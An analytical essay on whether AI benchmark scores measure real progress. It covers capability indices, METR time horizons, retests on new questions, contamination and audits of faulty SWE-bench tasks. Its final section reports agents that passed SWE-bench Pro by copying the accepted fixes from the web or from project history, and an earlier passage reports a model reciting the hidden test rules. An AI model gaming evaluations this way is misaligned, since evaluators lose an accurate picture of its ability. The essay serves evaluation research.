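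Recent models also show shrinking gains from extra effort. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra's results on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, at five effort settings: 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57. The first increase in effort added nine points, and the next three added five in total. Without the cost of each setting, we can't tell from these scores whether the relationship between score and cost is logarithmic.

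The main reply to Ord is that the price of reaching any given score falls quickly. In December 2025, a year after the o3 test, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same benchmark at $11.64 per task. o3's best result had cost an estimated $4,500 per task, nearly 400 times as much. Developers had a year to prepare for that benchmark, so part of the saving may not carry over to other work. But prices have fallen on older benchmarks too. Stanford HAI's 2025 report found that the price of matching GPT-3.5's score on MMLU dropped from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024.

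On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The newer model scored higher in less time, though less time doesn't necessarily mean a lower price.

Ord and his critics can both be right. With the methods available at any one time, each extra point costs more than the last. Better methods then make every score cheaper to reach, and last year's most expensive score becomes affordable. Prices therefore fall for a buyer who needs a fixed level of ability, even though a developer trying to set a new record still pays heavily for the last few points.

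Finding those better methods also takes effort, which could have diminishing returns. METR looked for such diminishing returns at Anthropic in a November 2026 report, which Anthropic partly redacted. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, the evidence included Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it again concerns benchmark scores.

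### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI built this index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, because individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, too soon to show a long trend. Epoch fits a logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark to estimate its difficulty and how steeply scores rise as models improve. Models that took more than one benchmark link the results. For example, if an old model and a middling one took the same easy test, and the middling one and a new one took the same hard test, the fit can place all three on one scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

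Record scores on the index rose by about 6 points a year among models that answer directly, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, record scores have risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Extending this second trend line, which used models released up to June 2026, gave a score of about 165 for early September. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), so progress had not slowed by that point. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

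Epoch's data also give a rough check on falling costs. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, scores 129.0, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, released eight months later, scores 130.8. Llama has 405 billion parameters and Gemma has 27 billion. Models of this type need compute roughly in proportion to their parameters, so Gemma reaches the same level with about a fifteenth of the compute per token.

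The index can hide differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version, but its 164 for software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

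Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. For example, if developers tune their models to those tests, the index will overstate the models' ability. Epoch reduces the problem by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but these steps mainly guard against selective reporting.

Finally, the index can't solve the problem that ability has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also raises this problem. Epoch designed its scale so that a ten-point gap should mean the same anywhere on it, but this holds only within the statistical model.

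### METR's time horizon

METR's alternative has units that anyone can understand, because it gives results in human working time. Contractors attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

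ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

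That doubling time means about tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had already found that pace. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of spending on compute, but the slowdown hadn't come by November 2026. The forecaster Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, which is close to a working week.

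The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend, largely because METR had few long tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 set, introduced in January 2026, contained 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. Results on such short tasks give almost no information about whether its horizon is 10 hours or 40. The 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

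In reply to the "bigger boat" critique, a METR researcher said that differences between models are more certain than the wide intervals suggest, since much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks and affects every model. But he agreed that the task set couldn't accurately measure Claude Opus 4.6. Adding long tasks is slow and difficult because people have to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes a human. METR and Epoch built a new set, MirrorCode, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

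The human times are also rough. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it had no valid human measurement for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the contractors on harder tasks were also more skilled, the doubling time might be wrong too, and METR's public data isn't enough to check this.

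Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor always reflects the same gain in ability. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale. Difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have reflected only a small gain in ability. This doesn't apply to the later growth beyond 30 minutes, where each doubling took a larger gain.

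METR's horizons and Epoch's index broadly agree. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's estimate in January for models since 2023. The two measures agree less closely on individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score about 150 on the index, but METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, while AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Both measures are also weighted towards work that a program can check, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

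### From trends to real work

Both trends plot ability against release dates, so they don't show how much ability rises with each unit of effort. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year while spending triples every year. Progress would look steady, even though each 14-point gain would cost three times as much as the last. METR also doesn't hold the cost of a run fixed. It limits tokens and time but checks that a model has had enough of both, so a longer horizon may partly reflect more expensive runs.

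A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people who know little about the project, and an experienced employee might finish the same work much faster. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and horizons have fitted freelance projects poorly.

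A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Users can't tell from the horizon alone which tasks they can rely on the model to do.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results concern how well models do these tasks, not how quickly they are improving at them.

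*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. To measure how much of a gain in benchmark scores carries over to real work, researchers would need to test successive models on the same real work, or run trials that vary the model people use.

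## Retesting models on new or altered questions

Giving successive models the same real work is slow and expensive. It is cheaper to keep the model and the kind of task the same and change only the questions. Any points the model gained from contamination or from tuning on the old questions should then disappear.

A lower score on new questions can have other causes, however. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts:

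old score − new score = fit to the old questions + difference in difficulty + sampling luck.

Researchers can estimate roughly how much luck could matter from the number of questions. It is harder to tell whether a score fell because the model was fitted to the old questions or because the new ones are more difficult, since either could lower a single model's score by ten points. Testing many models helps because developers of later models had more chances to tune them to the old questions. If fit is the main cause, later models' scores should fall more.

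### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, tests whether a program can identify which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. Recht's team built a new test of 10,000 images from Flickr, the source of the original photographs, using ones uploaded at about the same time. They paid online workers to check the images under instructions that closely matched the original ones. They also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

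On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than the one point or so that luck could explain. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. The drop is large, but it shrinks slightly as models improve. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, each point came with 1.7. Someone relying on the old tests would have overestimated every model's accuracy on new images, but not the improvement from one model to the next.

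Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new images were slightly harder. If the cause had mainly been developers fitting their models to the old images, the pass-through should have been below 1. To test whether image difficulty mattered, they built two more sets from the same pool, choosing images that more of the workers had matched to the right category. On the set with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2 points above the original score, compared with 12 points below it on the main new set. The images in all the sets had correct labels. The choice of images moved average accuracy by 14 points, and nearly all the neural networks in the study scored within a range about that wide.

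A pass-through above 1 doesn't prove that later models coped better with unfamiliar images, because a ceiling on the easier test can produce the same pattern. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped cumulative normal curve and the new images are half a standard deviation harder. Old scores of 90% and 95% then become about 78% and 87%, so a five-point gain on the old test becomes a nine-point gain on the new one. Measured by errors, the improvement was smaller on the new images. Between AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, and the best model in the study, errors fell by 61% on the old images and 50% on the new ones. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison would have missed any effect of fitting to the old test that lowered every model's new score by the same number of points.

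### Why rankings hold up better than scores

Researchers have found similar results to ImageNet's on other benchmarks. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation practice in machine learning. They report that years of reusing the same test questions had caused little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks and in more than 100 classification contests on the website Kaggle. The Kaggle evidence comes from a study led by Rebecca Roelofs, one of Recht's co-authors. Each Kaggle contest includes a retest, since contestants see their scores on one part of the test data and the organisers decide the final ranking on a hidden part. Liao's team warn that most of this evidence concerns sorting things into classes, and that tests of numerical prediction may suffer more from reuse.

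They also distinguish internal from external validity. A result has *internal validity* if it is sound on its own benchmark, which requires, for example, a fair comparison and a clean test set. Progress on a benchmark has *external validity* if it carries over to other problems. A retest on closely matched questions mainly checks internal validity.

Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues from such results that rankings are the real scientific product of benchmarks. Accuracy figures change even between similar data sets, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. Researchers built ImageNot, a data set that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

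Stable rankings help a researcher choose between two designs. But they are little help in judging diminishing returns, because a ranking stays the same whether a ten-point lead shrinks to nine points or to a tenth of a point.

Hardt also thinks that rankings of language models are less secure. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model trained on, so a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". Many benchmarks also average over several tasks, and the choice of tasks can decide which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed this with the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Ranking the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks put six different models first and produced almost 60 different orderings of the top three. The models and tasks are now old, but the choice of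 tasks can still affect rankings based on averages.

### From ImageNet to practical image tasks

Photographs similar to ImageNet's are an easy test of whether progress on ImageNet carries over. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six image datasets that people had collected to solve practical problems. They trained 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, further on each dataset and tuned the settings extensively. The table shows the results for networks above 70% on ImageNet, with every metric scaled from 0 to 100.

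| Practical task | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Protein patterns in cells | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | 0.11 |
| Melanoma (skin cancer) | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 |
| Satellite images | 0.00 |

Gains on ImageNet thus carried over in full to new photographs of the same kind, but hardly at all to four of these six practical tasks. Early progress had helped more. Across the whole range of networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the practical tasks, but this relationship weakened among the stronger networks.

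The same flattening could occur if the practical tasks were so easy that models were already near the maximum score, so Fang and colleagues compared their results with winning entries in public contests. On the eye-disease task, the winners reached 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians' labels. Extra data, larger images and more varied training pictures raised ResNet-50, an older network, to 0.896. ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, reached 0.890 with the same help. Scores on this task could therefore still improve, and these changes to training helped more than switching to a stronger ImageNet network. The satellite images had no such contest, so it is harder to rule out that models were already near the maximum there.

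The individual slopes are uncertain because ImageNet accuracy and success on the practical tasks were only loosely related among the stronger networks. Earlier work had also found consistent gains on 12 other data sets. All 12 consisted of web images, as ImageNet does, which suggests that progress carries over best to data from a similar source. David Hand had made a similar point about classifiers in banking.

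### Gains that came from unequal tuning

Some reported progress disappeared when researchers reran older methods under equal conditions, even without new questions. This happened in metric learning, which trains a program to place similar items close together. According to Liao and colleagues, when several teams gave older and newer methods the same network and the same amount of tuning, the best methods differed only marginally. Most of the apparent progress had come from newer papers using better networks and tuning their own methods more carefully than the competing ones.

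Product recommendation and document retrieval had similar problems. In recommendation, a well-tuned version of matrix factorisation, a simple, long-established way of predicting what a user will like, beat all the newer methods in the comparisons. In retrieval, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural-network method up to 2019. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a short news summary, adds that a language-model design from 1997 overtook newer designs once researchers adjusted its settings.

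Small leads are especially easy to produce by accident. Machine translation researchers long relied on a score called BLEU, which can change by up to 1.8 points depending on settings that papers often don't report. On one data set, the two best systems were 0.14 points apart.

These cases are failures of internal validity, and they predate today's language models. They mainly concern how much research effort raises scores. The newer systems often did score higher, but not because of the new ideas in the papers, so years of work on those ideas had raised scores less than the published results implied. Whether the remaining gains were useful in practice is a separate question.

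### New arithmetic problems for language models

The best-known retests of language models use GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models. They matched the new problems to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer, then checked the match in several ways. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

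Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the benchmark. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic.

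This careful matching makes GSM1k stronger evidence than most retests. Still, *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a drop on new questions could also come from an overlooked difference in difficulty, or from the model relying on the old questions' style. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations from memorisation.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the model's scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers also tested models on problems with an irrelevant clause added. In a problem about how many kiwis a man picked over three days, the clause was that five of them were smaller than average,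 and models tended to subtract the five. These additions reduced accuracy by as much as 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns rather than reason logically.

The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it looked. The 5,000 new versions come from only 100 original questions, so their results aren't independent. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for this, and only 8 showed a statistically significant change. About half of those eight changes were explained by the new versions containing larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. A test based on 100 original questions can easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other 12 models' scores may have dropped too. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the effect of irrelevant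 clauses.

Models have since become better at handling such changes. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared logical errors on original questions and on versions with different numbers. The error rate of the small Gemma 2 2B was 6 percentage points higher on the altered versions, GPT-4o's was about 1 point higher, and those of two other small models were slightly lower. In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* tested models on the same 100 problems, altered in seven ways at increasing strength. Stronger models largely coped with new formats and wordings, and distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

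### Practice for the type of test

A model can have an advantage on a benchmark without ever having seen its questions, if its training included many questions of the same type. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They took 56 base models (models that have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants) and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Their formula for accuracy is

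A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the compute used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 points on MMLU, the exam-style test, and 19 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. As a check, the researchers gave this training only to older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it.

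Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the question format. The usual version lists four options and asks the model to pick one. An alternative method doesn't list the options and instead checks which full answer the model gives the highest probability. The table shows the lead, in points, under each method.

| Benchmark | No list of options | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
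|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Memorisation would not explain this pattern well, because the questions are the same in every column. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but it is not clear that they knew more.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that giving models equal practice shrinks the apparent progress since November 2023, measured as higher scores for the same training compute, about sixfold. The trend gap is large here, unlike in the ImageNet retest. The five-sixths that disappears was not all fake, because practising mathematics problems teaches some mathematics, and someone who uses a model as it comes benefits from whatever practice the developer gave it. The result does show that older models could have caught up with little extra training. Larger models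 kept their advantage over smaller ones after the adjustment, so the extra compute had improved them in a way that practice alone did not.

### Retests of current models

Results from 2026 vary with the developer and the test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. They also found that, from mid-2024 to early 2025, the scores openly available models could reach with a given amount of training compute hardly changed on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics. This agrees with the finding that models of different ages do about equally well when they have had equal practice, except that models seem to have kept improving at mathematics.

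*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, has both public questions and private ones that no developer could have trained on. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two sets correlated at about 0.97, and no configuration did unusually well on the public questions compared with the private ones. This is reassuring, though the benchmark was so new that developers had probably had little time to train on its public questions.

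Scores seem to fall more when models are retested on altered versions of older and more popular benchmarks. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a retest of two models on altered versions of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. The altered versions, from a set called MaxxBench, change the requirements or the starting code, and their tests change to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5, but with so few tasks that could be chance. The scores may have fallen because the models were fitted to the original tasks or because the altered tasks are harder. Recht's team separated these explanations by comparing many models, which isn't possible with only two.

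More direct evidence comes from what the models write. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks done through a computer's command line, one task is to produce a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges specified. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses, since singers' ranges, for example, are fairly standard.

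The same paper also tested four base models on 20 benchmarks by letting them keep writing after they answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older programming test, including a spelling mistake in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. ERNIE lost 16.6, falling from 85.2 to 68.6, and moved from first place to last. Contamination can therefore change a ranking as well as inflate a score. The adjustment is harsh, because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's score on GSM8K drops from 91% to 17%, which surely understates its arithmetic. But the method also misses any leaked question that a model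 doesn't recite. All the models in these tests have openly available weights, so the results are a poor guide to the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### What new questions leave unchanged

Even a perfect retest can't show how well a model would do a real job, because the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones. One GSM1k problem gives the price of six shares and the profit the owner wants, and asks for the selling price per share. The question contains every figure the model needs, and the answer is a single number. An accountant has to find the figures, notice which ones are wrong and work out what the client wants to know. A model could do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k and still be bad at those tasks.

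Retests also miss any fault that the old and new questions share. If a programming benchmark's tests accept patches that break something the tests don't cover, the same kind of tests on new tasks will accept such patches too. The two scores will then be similar, and both too high.

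## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

Akhtar and colleagues, whose index showed saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark to see which were associated with saturation. They found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination, in 40 of the 60.

Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ SE.

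SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and the count of 29 covers benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7. The result depends heavily on how SE is calculated. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 80% and 75% on a test of 500 questions. The index is then about 0.85, but it would be about 0.03 if the formula used all 500 questions. When the researchers used the full number, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The "nearly half" figure is therefore much less secure than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

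Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, and larger ones less so. The effect of size comes partly from the formula itself, because a benchmark with more questions has a smaller standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that expert curation helped benchmarks resist saturation, while hiding the test questions did not. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence on hidden questions is weak. A private test can also saturate because models have become good at the task, so hiding the questions may still prevent cheating. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the researchers warn that age differences between the groups may still explain part of the result.

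Scores can also level off because some of the tasks are faulty. The best-documented example is in software engineering.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

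The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), which is about 16% of the whole benchmark.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a human patch that fixed three.

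An earlier report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), gave a lower estimate of 5% to 10% faulty tasks. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them (35%) faulty. If the same rate applied to all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. If it also applied to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved, the share would be 10%.

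OpenAI examined more tasks than Brand and Denain and found faults in a larger share of them, perhaps because at least six engineers reviewed each task. A harsher standard probably doesn't explain the difference, because Brand and Denain deliberately counted doubtful cases as invalid. Both audits concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so they provide little evidence about tests that let bad patches through.

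The 82 faulty tasks don't necessarily limit scores to about 84%, the maximum if no model could pass them, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model at 80.9% may therefore not have solved nearly all the other tasks. One of the 31 tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the software had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

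To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

OpenAI's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in software development. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months, but OpenAI didn't show that the rise came from those tasks. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out without remembering it.

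The faulty tests also affect METR's comparison of test results with project maintainers' judgement, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

### The replacement and its repair

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks cover several programming languages and require longer code changes. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

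AI agents investigated 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). In one task, the description shows a line beginning with one space, but the tests require two. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete patch could pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark.

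Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. The tasks that the engineers considered broken, excluding those with lenient tests, made up about 25% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these could have scored at most 75%. The best models scored higher, so they must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the hidden requirement, remembering it or finding the fix.

Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, has since repaired it with Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that AI agents had flagged. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to write a patch from the new text alone. The team kept the new instruction only if that patch passed.

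In all, they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. The table groups these 480 tasks by their main fault.

| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 247 | Lowers |
| Tests require something unstated | 141 | Lowers |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Raises |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | Raises |
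| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by about seven to one. But the 480 repaired tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, twice the share that OpenAI considered broken, because many of the repairs were minor. In 223 tasks, the engineers changed only the files that control grading, for example to stop the software from running out of memory. Such a fault may have caused a correct patch to fail only occasionally.

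On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, and even the weakest of the 11 systems scores 87.2%. This suggests that flaws in the tasks caused many of the earlier failures. But the repairs also made the benchmark easier by spelling out requirements and removing tasks. Some repairs came from a review of failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which may have favoured those two models.

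A near-perfect score on this repaired test doesn't mean that models can do nearly all software engineering. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for large, unfamiliar codebases. The median human solution changes 471 lines. For nearly half the tasks, the engineers supplied extra patches, including lazy and deliberately deceptive ones, to check whether the grader judged them correctly.

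| Model | Repaired SWE-bench Pro (%) | ExpertCrowd-SWE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 40.0 |

The scores are lower partly because Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult. The order of the models is more informative. Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2 points on the repaired benchmark but trails it by 17 on the harder one. Differences in setup may explain part of this reversal, but a two-point lead near the maximum score was a poor guide to performance on harder programming work.

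### Agents that look up the answer

SWE-bench's tasks are old bugs in public software, so the fixes are online, and a model that never saw a fix in training can sometimes find it during the test. Some versions of the test environment also contained the project's later history, including the change that fixed the bug.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 report from the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how often agents looked up existing fixes to benchmark tasks. An AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the project's history. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful attempts.

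Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access except to download software packages. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Claude had retrieved the answers for about 55 of its original 87 points (63% of 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points. It could therefore solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, so counting copied fixes greatly overstates how much copying raised the score.

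Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding tools and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. But its own model had the largest drop, and Dan and colleagues, who repaired SWE-bench Pro, found something similar. They report that a leading model had copied the official solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two-thirds, when it had no access to the code-sharing site GitHub.

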